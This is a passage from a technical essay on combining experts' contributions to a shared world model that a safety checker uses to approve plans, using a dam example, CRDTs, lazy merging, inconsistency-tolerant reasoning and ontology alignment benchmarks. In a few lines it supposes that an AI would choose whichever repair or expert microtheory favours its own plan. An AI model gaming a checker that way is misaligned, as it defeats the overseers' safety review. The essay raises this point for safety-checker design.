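This works for repairs because the edits record changes in the world, and both changes happened. It fails for the original disagreement between B and C because r comes out true although both experts reject it, as it would if their facts were pooled in Geolog. Starting from (0,0,0), their edits change the values in the same way as the two repairs, so a merge rule that uses only the values cannot distinguish the two cases.

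### Which constraints survive

Bailis and colleagues classify seventeen combinations of constraint and edit. Their list doesn't include disjointness or acyclicity, but simple counterexamples settle both.

| Constraint | Edits that are safe to merge | Edits that can break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required value: every gate has a name | Any edit, if replicas merge whole records | Deleting a gate while someone edits its capacity, if replicas merge field by field |
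| Uniqueness: no two river gauges share a number | Deleting gauges; taking new numbers from a block reserved for each replica | Two experts choosing the same number |
| References to existing items: every sensor belongs to a listed structure | Adding sensors; deleting a structure along with every sensor that refers to it | Deleting only the structure while someone attaches a sensor |
| Limit on a total: planned releases stay below 500 cubic metres a second | Reducing releases | Two experts each adding a release of 300 |
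| Disjointness: the spillway isn't both clear and blocked | Withdrawing claims | One expert adding "clear" while another adds "blocked" |
| Acyclicity: no causal loops | Removing links; inserting a new variable between two that are already in order | One expert adding a link from gate to river level, another adding the reverse |

Most constraints on ordinary business data can be maintained without coordination. In TPC-C, a standard database benchmark based on a wholesale supplier, ten of the twelve constraints are invariant confluent. Bailis and colleagues built a prototype that coordinated only where necessary, and it processed 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, about 25 times the previous best. World models probably need more coordination, because their most important constraints connect claims from different specialists.

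But coordination is fast enough for human contributors. Bailis and colleagues estimated that servers in Virginia and Oregon could agree on about 12 conflicting transactions a second, and servers in eight regions around the world on about two. Two a second is plenty for a panel of dam engineers. It could become a bottleneck for thousands of AI agents, but only where they edit the same items.

The analysis also protects only constraints that somebody has written down. If nobody recorded the rule that one gate must stay usable, every test would pass even with both gates closed.

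### What a checker can conclude from one replica

Even if every merge is valid, a checker may be reading a replica that hasn't received the latest edits. The CALM theorem describes when this matters. It states that a problem has a consistent solution without coordination exactly when it is monotone, meaning that further input can extend an answer but never retract it. The original proof covered programs in Datalog, a simple logic language made of facts and if-then rules. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the result to any system that can be described by a table of inputs and permitted outputs.

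Hellerstein's running example is an election with three voters and two candidates. A server can announce the winner once two ballots for the same candidate have arrived, because the third can't change the result. If it has received one ballot for each candidate, it can safely report "no majority yet". To declare "no majority" final, it would have to close the polls, ruling out outcomes that were still possible. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable choice a commitment, and argues that the purpose of coordination is to enforce commitments.

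For the dam, "someone has reported a crack" is monotone, because no later edit can make it false once it is true. "Nobody has reported a crack" isn't, since a report may still be on its way. A checker with a single replica can therefore refuse a fast release as soon as it receives a report, without consulting anyone. It can't safely approve a release this way, because approval requires that there are no reports, including any it hasn't received yet.

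So approval needs some kind of cutoff for edits. A server could declare that version 212 contains exactly the edits it received by noon, and every checker would use that version while contributors kept editing their own replicas. Databases do something similar when they agree on one log of commands and replay it at every replica, and Hellerstein proves that coordination at that one stage can be enough for all the later ones. The resulting version can still be wrong, and if a crack report arrives at 12:01, the operators need a new version before they open the gate.

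### Combining data types can bring back deleted data

A world model needs more than one register or set, and data types that work separately can fail when combined. Yanakieva and colleagues built a tool called CRDTLog to find such problems during design. The developer writes a Datalog specification of what should happen when edits conflict, then a design that builds the application from simpler CRDTs. The tool runs both on the same randomly generated edit histories and compares the results.

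Their case study is a graph, which could equally be a causal diagram of the dam. Every link must connect two existing nodes. If one user links n to m while another deletes m, the software can drop the link or cancel the deletion, and the researchers argue that neither choice is right for every application. In one of their two versions of the graph, deleting a node also deletes its links. But if someone else adds a link to that node at the same time, the node and the new link stay.

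The obvious design for this version used a set of nodes and, for each node, a separate set of outgoing links. It failed when one user removed a link from n while another deleted n itself. Removing the link counted as an update to n's set of links, and updates to those sets beat deletions, so the set came back with links from a node that no longer existed. This happened even though the node set and the link sets each worked correctly by their own rules. The researchers fixed the problem by putting all the links in a single set of pairs.

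They then tested both versions of the graph with 5 or 10 replicas and between 20 and 1,000 edits. The design matched the specification in all 1,000 histories for each of the eight settings. Tests with 1,000 edits took around half a second each, but the time rose steeply beyond that, so the tool is suited to checking designs rather than running a large model. Random histories might miss a rare clash, but the researchers also proved by hand that the repaired design never leaves a link without its node.

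Neither the tests nor the proof can show that the specification is what dam engineers would want. Suppose B deletes the spillway because a crew has sealed it with concrete, while C attaches a debris sensor to it. The merged graph follows the specification, yet it contains the spillway again, with the sensor but none of its earlier links.

### CatColab, Automerge and GAIOS

Automerge is a library of CRDTs for shared documents, developed by Ink & Switch, an independent research lab. CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling tool, relies on it. According to the institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), the developers rebuilt the system to make Automerge documents its authoritative record, because supporting formatted text required features that ordinary data files lack.

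The same release also added a way to combine models without CRDT merging. A user can import an existing model as a component and state which of its variables match those in the larger model. For example, a predator-prey model can appear twice in a model of foxes, rabbits and grass, with rabbits as the prey in one copy and the predators in the other. So far this works only for the simplest class of modelling languages in CatColab. It would let an engineer connect a flood model to a power model through a shared gate, but it wouldn't settle whether the gate holds. The Topos Institute's *CatColab* says the project aims to make combining people's models as automatic as it can be without sacrificing truth, and Automerge provides the automation.

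GAIOS is a platform that Ink & Switch is building for ARIA's programme. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* describes it as a common foundation for connecting the modelling and simulation tools of the programme's other teams, and Automerge provides its version control. In a funding request on the website Manifund, Ink & Switch describes GAIOS as an operating system for humans and language models working together on safety-critical tasks. The lab also plans to build on Automerge's technology for Geolog, whose prototype has no documented merge command. Ink & Switch credits Dalrymple with recognising that working with untrusted contributors requires version control and a reviewable history, and says the programme will probably not achieve all its goals.

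GAIOS controls access with Keyhive, which works without a central server. Every document has a cryptographic key, and the document's controllers can grant access to other keys, which may belong to people, devices or groups. Ink & Switch's *Keyhive* lists permissions to synchronise, read, write and administer data. A relay server needs only permission to synchronise, so it can pass encrypted documents along without being able to read them.

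The membership records are themselves a CRDT, so they can conflict too. In its design notes for Keyhive, Ink & Switch asks what should happen if two administrators revoke each other's access at the same time, or if a contributor who has lost access submits an edit dated before the revocation. When the lab introduced GAIOS, Keyhive already controlled access to GAIOS documents at the network boundary, but the lab was still working on end-to-end encryption and on blocking backdated edits. It released the early Keyhive code before any security audit and warned against using it in production.

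Keyhive also leaves out human identity by design. It can show that a key had permission to change g, but not whether the key belongs to a structural engineer or to the company that sells the dam's electricity. It cannot show whether ten keys belong to ten people, which would matter if the experts voted.

Ink & Switch acknowledges that merged paragraphs may not make sense together, and expects users to repair them. It considers this a major improvement on Git, which often gets stuck until someone intervenes. That is probably true for prose, because people read the result and notice the problem. But a safety checker might act on a merged model before any person has read it, so Git's interruption could be useful there.

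### Recording claims separately from deciding between them

The safest use of a CRDT here may be to store contributions without trying to resolve their contradictions. Each claim is stored with its author, time and evidence in a set that only grows, and replicas merge by taking the union. Retractions are added as new entries. *StateFuse* (2026), a memory system for groups of AI agents, works roughly this way. It merges sets of unchangeable operations and records conflicts as explicit objects on top of them.

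A separate program then computes the world model from the set of entries. If the program is deterministic, replicas with the same entries will compute the same model, whatever rule the program uses. It could follow the latest entry, the majority or the most cautious expert, and the operators could change the rule without losing any evidence. The record also provides most of the traceability the operators need. For example, if C turns out to be right about the gate, they can find who said otherwise and when.

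For the dam, every replica would hold the same set of nine claims from three experts, but someone would still have to choose the rule that turns them into a single value for r.

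## Keeping rival versions in the model

The nine stored claims about the dam can stay separate for now. Suppose C is the last to merge, and Git reports a conflict on the line about the spillway. C has to choose between "clear" and "blocked" without knowing that B inspected the spillway this morning. If C keeps "clear", the merged file doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

Merge tools often put people in this position. In *Work in Parallel, Without Fear*, a talk to software developers, Schürmann (2026) complained that people who hit a conflict must resolve it "immediately", "unilaterally" and "without context". Nieminen's *Real-time Collaborative Resolving of Merge Conflicts* also notes that they may not know enough to settle it. Better automation would only partly help. *Turning Merge Conflicts Into Conflict-Induced Variability* (Ohrndorf, Boll and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of the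 best automatic resolvers at about 75% on narrow benchmarks. Newer AI models may well do better, but no program can work out from two files what B saw at the spillway.

The main evidence from users comes from Wieland's doctoral thesis, *Conflict-tolerant Model Versioning* (2011). Eighteen people from industry and research worked in six groups of three. Each group edited two small software models, following change requests that Wieland had written to conflict with one another. For the first model they used EMF Compare, a standard tool, and anyone who checked in changes after the first person had to resolve the conflicts alone. For the second they used Wieland's own tool, which put everyone's changes into one model and marked the conflicts for the group to resolve together.

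In every group that used EMF Compare, the final model contained none of the changes made by the person who checked in first. The second person lost nearly all of theirs. Participants often didn't understand the conflicts, so they ignored the others' changes and kept their own. All 18 participants agreed that Wieland's tool made the conflicts and the merged model easier to understand.

Those ratings are weak evidence. Wieland ran the sessions, the groups always used EMF Compare first, and every questionnaire statement was worded in favour of the new tool. Only the new tool came with a joint session for resolving conflicts, so discussion may explain much of the benefit. When asked whether the new tool merged changes more correctly, 8 of the 18 participants answered "don't know". The lost edits are stronger evidence because participants could check the final model for their own changes.

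Wieland, Langer and colleagues argued in *Turning Conflicts into Collaboration* (2013) that resolving conflicts immediately works well once a team has a settled view of the system, but that tolerating them is more useful before then. A large world model will have settled and unsettled parts at the same time, so it probably needs both approaches.

### Lazy merging

Schürmann and Steffen (2022), in *Lazy Merging*, separate merging from resolving. They divide a document into cells, which are the smallest parts that can conflict, and give each cell a permanent identifier. In the dam model, g, s and r would each be a cell. The system works like this:

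1. An edit assigns a value to a cell. The system records it along with the fact that it came after every edit already in that contributor's copy.
2. The new edit supersedes all those earlier edits to the same cell.
3. To merge two copies, the system takes the union of their recorded edits.
4. A cell's current values are the ones that no later edit has superseded. If two people edited the cell without seeing each other's work, it keeps both values.
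5. To resolve the conflict, someone assigns the cell a new value, which supersedes the rivals.

Schürmann and Steffen prove that this merge is a join, like the merge of a state-based CRDT. It includes every recorded edit, adds no ordering that wasn't already in one of the copies, and has exactly one possible result. The order and number of merges don't affect the outcome. A rejected value can't reappear by accident, because the edit that resolved the conflict stays in the history permanently. If two people resolve the same conflict differently, their answers become a new pair of rival versions.

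Lazy merging is close to a multi-value register, but it also keeps each cell's full history, and people can keep editing around a conflict or pass it to a colleague who knows more. Schürmann has shown lazy merging in Cinco Cloud, a modelling tool, and a similar display of conflicts built on Automerge, which can return all the conflicting values on request. CatColab and GAIOS both use Automerge, so their developers could probably display conflicts in the same way. It is harder to make the rest of the application handle cells that have two values. Schürmann compares this to error handling, which affects nearly every part of a program.

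In the dam example, lazy merging can still miss the disagreement. Like Git, it combines B's and C's edits to the base (1,1,1) into (0,0,0), with no conflict to display. The merge accounts for every edit, but B, who believes that the gate holds, never edited g.

If all three experts write every cell, lazy merging, like the multi-value register, doesn't record in the cells that B's 1 for g belonged with B's 0 for s. Schürmann and Steffen acknowledge this limit. In their example, two cells could only have been (B,B) or (C,C), but after the merge they appear to allow all four combinations. The full history still contains the link between values, so a better program could recover it.

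### Edits that record their premises

The *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* offers a way to detect the disagreement that lazy merging misses. Each edit lists its premises, the earlier edits whose effects it relies on. An edit discards an earlier one if it overrides that edit's effect. Two simultaneous edits conflict when one discards a premise of the other.

For example, Alice extends a lunch meeting to two o'clock while Bob moves it to another restaurant. They changed different fields, so most tools would accept both edits. But Alice extended the meeting only because she expected it to stay where it was. If she includes a "touch" on the location in her edit, the current location becomes a premise of that edit. Bob's change then discards her premise, so the system reports a conflict.

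Suppose the dam model stores only g and s and computes r from them. B sets s to 0 and touches g, because B's assessment assumes the gate holds. C sets g to 0 and touches s. Each edit now discards a premise of the other, so the system reports a conflict. A, who changed nothing, could apparently submit an edit that only touches g and s. This edit would conflict with both of the others, and the store would then have a record that A checked the dam and found nothing wrong.

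Someone resolves a conflict by writing an edit that replaces the conflicting ones and may cancel some of them. Unlike lazy merging, the algorithm suspends synchronisation until this happens, so it brings back the interruption that Schürmann complained about. The paper's proof sketches guarantee agreement between replicas only after contributors have resolved every conflict and stopped adding edits. A store could use premises to find conflicts and lazy merging to keep them, though neither paper describes this combination. Experts would still have to choose their premises well, because premises that touch too little leave conflicts hidden, while touching everything makes almost any two edits conflict.

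### Drawing conclusions from contradictory claims

A safety checker can use a store of rival claims only if it has a rule for what follows from them. Classical logic is unsuitable because it would let the checker prove anything from a contradiction. The standard alternative in logic and database research starts from repairs. A repair is a maximal consistent subset of the stored claims, meaning that it satisfies the integrity constraints, which stay fixed, and that adding any other stored claim would produce a contradiction.

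Pooling the three experts' claims gives six distinct ones: g, not-g, s, not-s, r and not-r. A repair can contain only one claim from each pair, and r must be true exactly when g and s are. This leaves four repairs:

- g, s and r (A's version)
- g, not-s and not-r (B's version)
- not-g, s and not-r (C's version)
- not-g, not-s and not-r (nobody's version)

A checker could accept whatever holds in at least one repair, whatever holds in every repair, or only what follows from the claims that all the repairs share. The last two give the same answer for the dam, but they can differ. Suppose one expert puts the gate's capacity at 400 cubic metres a second, another puts it at 550, and a constraint allows each gate only one capacity. There are then two repairs, one for each number.

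| Rule | Is a fast release safe? | What is the gate's capacity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one repair | Accepts both "safe" and "unsafe" | Accepts both 400 and 550 |
| Every repair | Accepts neither | At least 400 and at most 550 |
| Shared claims only | Accepts neither | No conclusion |

The permissive rule is unsuitable for approving plans. It avoids the worst failure, since each conclusion follows from some consistent set of claims, but an AI could choose whichever repair favours its plan. One step could even rely on the gate holding and the next on the gate having failed. The rule could also accept a fast release without A's support. If only B and C had contributed, g from B and s from C would form a repair, and r would follow, as it would in Geolog.

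The cautious rules block the release, but in this example they also discard everything the experts contributed. No claim about the dam holds in all four repairs, so the checker has only the constraint, as if someone had deleted all three versions. Yet every expert believes that at least one of the gate and the spillway is working. This agreement is lost because pooling separates the claims in each version and so allows the fourth repair. If the store treats each expert's version as a single unit, there are only three repairs, and "g or s" holds in all of them. A fast release is safe in only one, so the cautious rules still block it. This is a good reason to keep the links between cells that lazy merging loses.

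Using only shared claims is often the easiest rule to compute. A program can look for minimal conflicts, which are inconsistent sets of claims that become consistent if any one claim is removed, and exclude every claim that belongs to one. The dam example has six minimal conflicts. Three are direct contradictions, and the others are r with not-g, r with not-s, and g and s together with not-r. When each conflict involves only a few claims, the program can find the conflicts without listing all the repairs. Schürmann and Steffen similarly suggest that a code generator could build only the parts of a program that don't depend on an unresolved conflict.

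None of these rules accounts for how many experts support a claim or how good their evidence is. If 99 engineers report that the gate holds and one reports that it doesn't, g still drops out of the shared claims. One careless or dishonest contributor can therefore block a plan under the cautious rules or get one approved under the permissive rule.

### Separate contexts and viewpoints

Another approach is to store rival claims separately. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to encode common-sense knowledge, divides its knowledge base into microtheories. Each should be internally consistent but may contradict the others. A microtheory can inherit claims from more general ones, and users choose which microtheory to query. For example, the claim that vampires exist can be true in a microtheory about a novel and false in one about the real world.

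For the dam, a general microtheory would hold the constraint, and A, B and C would each have their own microtheory that inherits it. A's would imply that a fast release is safe, and B's and C's would imply that it isn't. There is no contradiction as long as no microtheory inherits from those of two experts. The operators still have to decide which expert's microtheory to query, and if the AI can choose, it will query A's.

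Microtheories work best when the claims apply to different situations. B might mean that the spillway is blocked in winter and C that it is clear in summer, in which case both claims belong in the model. Microtheories are less helpful when the experts disagree about the same spillway at the same time.

Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned system must do, have a similar tradition, the viewpoints approach. Each participant keeps a partial description in a notation that suits them, with rules for checking it against the others' descriptions. The operators' viewpoint might be a release schedule and the hydrologist's a set of equations. Ohrndorf and colleagues trace their tolerance of conflicts to two papers from this period. In one, Finkelstein and colleagues (1994) translated viewpoints into logic to find contradictions, and wrote rules for what people should do about each kind.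 People might correct an inconsistency immediately, ask its author about it, or leave it until a later stage.

Balzer (1991) proposed relaxing a constraint when someone violates it and marking the data involved. People could see the marks and work on the problem, while programs that couldn't handle inconsistent data would skip the marked data. A safety checker is such a program, so it would reject any certificate that used g, but the engineers could keep discussing g in the shared store.

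### Letting rival models compete

The proposed Gaia Network would use many competing models to build the kind of world model that Dalrymple described in 2022. Each model would describe one part of the world, such as a single farm, and anyone could publish one. Several models of the same thing could coexist, and users would choose those that made the most accurate predictions for them, much as they choose between websites.

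The models would be probabilistic, so each participant could measure how much a new model or data set helped explain its observations. Participants could buy and sell models and data, and a source whose information repeatedly proved unreliable would lose buyers. The network's designers argue that a flood of bad models would only add noise, because nothing would be deleted and participants could always go back to the good ones. They built a prototype in 2023 and tried it on land-use projects in Colombia, but it lacked some crucial parts of the full design.

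This could work well for river levels, where a model makes a prediction every hour that can soon be checked. It suits rare disasters much less well. Suppose one model puts the chance of the gate failing during a fast release at one in a thousand, and another puts it at one in ten. Twenty releases without a failure would favour the first model by only about 8 to 1, and if the second model is right, the chance of at least one failure in those releases is about 88%. The operators would have to compare the models on something safer to observe, such as how far the gate bends under a normal load, and assume that success there carries over to a fast release.

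Letting users choose any model is also a problem when they have a stake in the answer. The company that sells the dam's electricity might prefer a model because more releases pass under it. The people overseeing the AI would have to choose the model before seeing the plan, or require the plan to pass under several models.

### Do stored conflicts pile up?

One objection to keeping rival versions is that people will put off resolving conflicts until the model is useless. Schürmann and Steffen concede that too many rival values can make a document incomprehensible. The number of possible versions also grows quickly, with 20 independent yes-or-no disputes allowing about a million.

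Constraints and tests can rule out many of these combinations. In an example from Ohrndorf and colleagues, two programmers' edits to a small graph library produce three conflicts and so eight possible programs. Four don't compile and two more fail a test. The remaining two differ in a single design choice, so the programmers have one question to answer instead of three. In the dam example, the constraint cuts eight combinations to four. If an inspector then finds that the gate is cracked, a fast release is unsafe whatever the state of the spillway. If the gate holds, one more inspection settles the rest. Ohrndorf and colleagues plan a tool to look for the questions that eliminate the most combinations.

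They also expect that people will still need to resolve some conflicts at once, especially those from large reorganisations. If one hydrologist renames every river gauge while others are editing them, settling the names immediately could prevent hundreds of later conflicts. They have not yet tested their approach in the field, so nobody knows how quickly unresolved conflicts would accumulate in a real project.

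Some conflicts disappear when people find that both sides are right under different conditions. *Towards Test-Driven Conflict Resolution* (Schürmann and Steffen, 2025) describes an interpreter that can run a program with unresolved conflicts, pausing at each one so that a developer can try the options. In its example, two developers of an adventure game disagree about whether a cottage door leads to a treasure or a locked chest. One test expects the treasure if the player has found a key, and another expects the chest if the player has not. The system compares the two runs and proposes a rule that checks for the key. Tests might similarly show that the gate passes 400 cubic metres a second when the reservoir is low and 550 when it is full. Finding such conditions automatically is still an open problem in general, and Schürmann and Steffen had not yet evaluated their method with users.

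Real disagreements remain, and under the cautious rules each one removes something that a proof could have used. Suppose 2% of the claims in a world model are in dispute, and a plan's proof needs 50 claims. If the disputes are spread at random, the chance that all 50 are undisputed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If 5% of claims are in dispute, the chance falls to about 8%. Actual disputes probably cluster, so many plans would be unaffected while almost any plan involving the gate would be blocked. The objection is therefore strongest for plans that draw on many fields, which are also the ones that most need a shared world model.

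Stored conflicts therefore need managing. Schürmann and Steffen suggest labelling a conflict with the people who should look at it, or with a date it can wait until. A dispute about a disused river gauge could wait for years, but the one about the gate needs a named engineer and a deadline before the storm.

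## Ontology merging: when experts use terms differently

Before that engineer tries to settle the dispute about the gate, someone should check that the experts mean the same thing by their terms. Two dam engineers might enter different "safe loads" for the gate, 900 tonnes and 600 tonnes. Both numbers can be correct if 900 is the largest load that leaves the gate undamaged and 600 is the largest load the operators allow in routine use.

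A merge rule that compares only the numbers will treat the two limits as conflicting values. *Co-evolution of RDF Datasets* (Faisal, Endris and colleagues, 2016) lists rules for reconciling two copies of a dataset, including choosing a value at random, taking the most common one and averaging. Averaging here gives 750 tonnes, which is neither the damage limit nor the operating limit.

Faisal and colleagues also explain why a program can't recognise a conflict from the values alone. In their example, one copy of a dataset lists the politician Adrian Sanders as an agent and the other as a member of parliament. These entries conflict only if the dataset declares the two classes disjoint, meaning nothing can belong to both. One copy also gives his birth year as 1959 and the other as 1959-01-01. The dataset allows only one birth year per person, so the program has to choose between them, although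 both probably record the same year.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary with axioms that define how its terms are related. Ontology matching means searching different ontologies for terms whose meanings correspond. It produces an alignment, which is a list of mappings. Each mapping labels a term in one ontology as equivalent to, broader than, or narrower than a term in the other.

### Merging along an alignment

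Once there is an alignment, the merge is mechanical. A program first renames every term so that the two vocabularies have nothing in common, which stops it from treating two uses of "safe load" as the same term by accident. It then combines all the axioms and joins each pair of terms listed as equivalent in the alignment. The result is a pushout, the same construction that merges patches, except that the shared part is the alignment instead of an earlier version of the file. A "narrower than" mapping needs a small bridge between the ontologies, containing both terms and an axiom linking them.

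The pushout contains only what follows from the two ontologies and the alignment, and it is unique apart from the choice of names. Merging therefore requires judgement only in choosing the alignment, where a mistake can do a lot of damage.

### A mapping that looks right

Suppose a design engineer (D) and a test engineer (T) have each written a small ontology of loads on the gate. A proof load is a deliberately high load that engineers apply once as a test. The axioms below use description logic, a family of languages for ontologies, in which ⊑ means "every … is a …", ≡ means "is equivalent to" and ¬ means "not".

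| Label | Axiom | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d1 | D:SafeLoad ⊑ D:RoutineLoad | Every safe load is within the routine limit |
| d2 | D:RoutineLoad ⊑ D:HarmlessLoad | No routine load damages the gate |
| t1 | T:ProofLoad ⊑ T:SafeLoad | Every proof load is safe |
| t2 | T:ProofLoad ⊑ ¬T:RoutineLoad | No proof load is within the routine limit |
| t3 | T:StormLoad ⊑ T:SafeLoad | Every storm load is safe |
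| m1 | D:SafeLoad ≡ T:SafeLoad | The two kinds of safe load are the same |
| m2 | D:RoutineLoad ≡ T:RoutineLoad | The two routine limits are the same |

Each engineer's axioms are true in the sense that engineer intended. The mapping m2 is also correct. The mapping m1 matches two identical names, and most people would probably approve it, but it is wrong. Now take any proof load:

1. It is safe in T's sense. (t1)
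2. It is therefore safe in D's sense. (m1)
3. It is therefore routine in D's sense. (d1)
4. It is therefore routine in T's sense. (m2)
5. But it isn't routine in T's sense. (t2)

So there can't be any proof loads. Logicians call a class that can't have members unsatisfiable, and they call an ontology that contains such a class incoherent. The merged model isn't yet contradictory, because it would be true in a world where nobody ever tested a gate, so a consistency check on the day of the merge would have found nothing wrong. But once the test engineer records last March's 800-tonne test as a proof load, the model contradicts itself and the checker can prove that any plan is safe.

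A program can find the axioms responsible by removing each axiom in turn and putting it back only if proof loads become possible without it. Here it discards d2 and t3 and keeps d1, t1, t2, m1 and m2. This set is minimal, since removing any one of the five makes proof loads possible. A large ontology can contain several such sets for the same error, and a repair has to remove or weaken at least one axiom in each.

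### Deleting and weakening

Repairs work much as they did for contradictory claims, and Zendron and Peñaloza (2025) note that an ontology often has many possible repairs. The gate ontology has five, one for each axiom in the minimal set. The table also includes two repairs that change an axiom instead of deleting it.

| Repair | Effect on the merged model |
| --- | --- |
| Delete t2 | Proof loads and storm loads become routine |
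| Delete t1 | Storm loads become routine, and proof loads might be unsafe |
| Delete m2 | Proof loads and storm loads become routine in D's sense |
| Delete d1 | Safe loads might be neither routine nor harmless |
| Delete m1 | All the engineers' axioms remain, but nothing connects the two kinds of safe load |
| Weaken d1 to D:SafeLoad ⊑ D:HarmlessLoad | Safe loads are harmless but might not be routine |
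| Weaken m1 to D:SafeLoad ⊑ T:SafeLoad | All the engineers' axioms remain, and D's safe loads are also safe in T's sense |

All seven make proof loads possible again. But three of the five deletions leave a model in which the gate can carry storm loads every day, so an automatic repair that picked a deletion at random would more likely than not produce a dangerous model.

Weakening replaces an axiom with a weaker one, which *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) defines as one that has some, but not all, of the original's consequences. The weakened m1 fits this definition because it keeps one direction of the equivalence and drops the other.

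*Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* (Troquard, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program can find weaker axioms automatically. Given an axiom "every X is a Y", the program can replace X with a slightly narrower class or Y with a slightly broader one. It finds these classes in a consistent reference version of the ontology, because in an inconsistent one every class would count as both broader and narrower than every other. According to d2, the next class above "routine" is "harmless", so replacing "routine" with "harmless" in d1 gives the weakened d1 in the table. Repeated weakening can always reach an axiom that is trivially true, so in the worst case the method has the same effect as deleting the axiom.

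Troquard and colleagues prove that checking a single such step has no higher worst-case complexity than ordinary reasoning in the same language. For EL, a simple description logic that many large medical vocabularies use, the check takes polynomial time. In their tests on existing life-science ontologies, weakening preserved significantly more of the original class hierarchy than deletion did.

That measure doesn't show whether a repair is correct. Weakening d1 preserves more than deleting it, but the design engineer's axiom was true, and the merged model no longer contains the operating limit. The program can't identify m1 as the cause, because all five axioms contribute equally to the error. *An Approach for Repairing* (2021) describes a method that treats mappings as ordinary axioms that a repair can remove or weaken, and that consults an oracle, in practice a domain expert, at several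 steps. It would be sensible to ask that expert about the mappings first, because the engineers presumably know what they mean by their own terms, while the mapping's author had to guess what both of them meant.

The faulty mapping correctly implied that every load the test engineer considers safe is harmless, and even the best repair in the table loses that conclusion. To recover such conclusions, Li and Lambrix (2024), in *Repairing Networks of ℇℒ⊥ Ontologies using Weakening and Completing*, add correct axioms as well as removing wrong ones. Here the test engineer could confirm "T:SafeLoad ⊑ D:HarmlessLoad", which would restore the lost conclusion without the error.

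### The conservativity test

If the test engineer had never mentioned proof loads, the merged model would have no unsatisfiable class, and m1 would pass every check so far. But t3, m1, d1 and m2 would still together imply that every storm load is routine, a claim the test engineer never made despite using both terms.

A merge passes the conservativity test for a contributor if every statement that follows from the merged model and uses only that contributor's terms already followed from the contributor's own model. There are infinitely many such statements, so programs usually test simple ones, such as whether the merge has made one named class a subclass of another.

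A merge can fail the test and still be correct. Experts combine their models partly to learn things none of them could have worked out alone, including things about their own terms. If the design office had shown that this gate can carry storm loads routinely, the new conclusion would be true and useful. So the system should probably ask the test engineer, "Is every storm load routine?", and hold back any approval that depends on the answer.

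The test also offers some protection against manipulation. The company that sells the dam's electricity wouldn't need to lie about the gate if it could get m1 into the model. A mapping can change what the checker approves as much as a false measurement can, so it needs the same provenance and review, even though it looks like a clerical detail.

### How well programs find alignments

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run an annual contest for ontology-matching programs for about twenty years. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 programs. Most tasks use the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of proposed mappings that are correct) with recall (the share of correct mappings that the program finds). A perfect score is 1.

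| Task in 2025 | Best system | F-measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse and human anatomy | Matcha | 0.94 |
| Two disease vocabularies, without training examples | LogMap-Bio | 0.91 |
| Conference organisation, 21 pairs of ontologies | ALIN | 0.65 |
| Circular economy, 2 pairs | LogMap | 0.65 |
| Industrial product catalogues, including broader and narrower terms | MDMapper | 0.09 |

The anatomy score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that only matches identical names gets 0.77. Matcha's precision was 0.95, so about one mapping in twenty was wrong. If a safety proof relied on ten of its mappings and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 40%.

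The product catalogue test, which OAEI introduced in 2025, is a better guide to the safe-load problem, where the correct mapping is "narrower than". The best average score for the industrial catalogues was about 13%, even under a more lenient measure that gives credit for overlap.

Another task is to match four ontologies of rivers and lakes to one ontology of surface water, often with complex mappings of the same type as "an accepted paper is a paper whose decision is acceptance". The best scores for the four pairs, which measure how closely a proposed mapping resembles the correct one, ranged from 0.11 to 0.57. A dam model would need such mappings. For example, T's safe load might correspond to any load in D's ontology that is below the damage limit and lasts less than an hour.

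A high F-measure doesn't guarantee a usable merge. On the conference task, ALIN scored 0.65 and LogMap 0.64, but 7 of ALIN's alignments were incoherent and none of LogMap's were. LogMap's alignments still broke the conservativity test 21 times, compared with 111 for ALIN. For a safety checker, LogMap's result is clearly better. On the anatomy task, only four of the eleven systems produced a coherent alignment, and all four were versions of LogMap, which repairs its own output.

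Confidence scores can mislead too. On the circular-economy task, every mapping that Matcha gave its highest confidence score was wrong. The organisers found that all four systems had matched terms just because their names shared a word, which is how m1 got into the gate model.

#### Language models as matchers

Language models have improved matching on some tasks, but not reliably. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes a system that was entered in eight tracks and relies on commercial language models in its main version. Agent-OM came second on the anatomy track with a score of 0.92, and it was the first system to find any matches between French and Italian archaeological terms. But it scored only 0.21 on a pair of cancer vocabularies where LogMapLLM, which adds a language model to LogMap, scored 0.78. On the conference track, its alignments also had more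 consistency violations than any other system's.

LogMapLLM's results suggest that language models work better alongside a logical matcher than in place of one. On anatomy, it scored 0.90 to plain LogMap's 0.88, and its alignment was still coherent. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) studies this approach, in which the language model judges only the mappings that a conventional program leaves uncertain.

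Benchmark scores may also overstate how well prompting works on new material. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Macilenti and colleagues applied a prompting method that had worked on OAEI's benchmarks to a larger, unpublished alignment. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on broader and narrower terms. They attributed the drop to those terms and the larger number of candidates, but the models might also have seen the public benchmarks in training.

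*AgentMap* (2026) is designed for both difficulties. It retrieves a short list of candidate terms, and then language-model agents explore the hierarchy around them to choose a term and a relation. A separate step compares their result with one based on the wording and resolves any disagreement. For "safe load", such a system could in principle return "narrower than", where an older matcher could return only "equivalent" or nothing.

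Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues reported a "performance plateau" among existing methods in 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the best systems today would probably score higher. OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) repeats the test of broader and narrower terms and adds a track on defence, intelligence and security. Experts had validated the new track's answer key, but the dataset from OAEI (2026) includes versions from before and after logical repair. Expert approval of each mapping evidently doesn't guarantee that the mappings are logically consistent with one another.

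### People checking and preventing mismatches

If programs can't align terms reliably, the system can ask people, but their mistakes also affect the result. OAEI simulates this by letting a matcher question an artificial user who answers wrongly at a fixed rate. The figures below are F-measures on the conference task.

| User's error rate | ALIN | LogMap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No user | 0.67 | 0.69 |
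| 0% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
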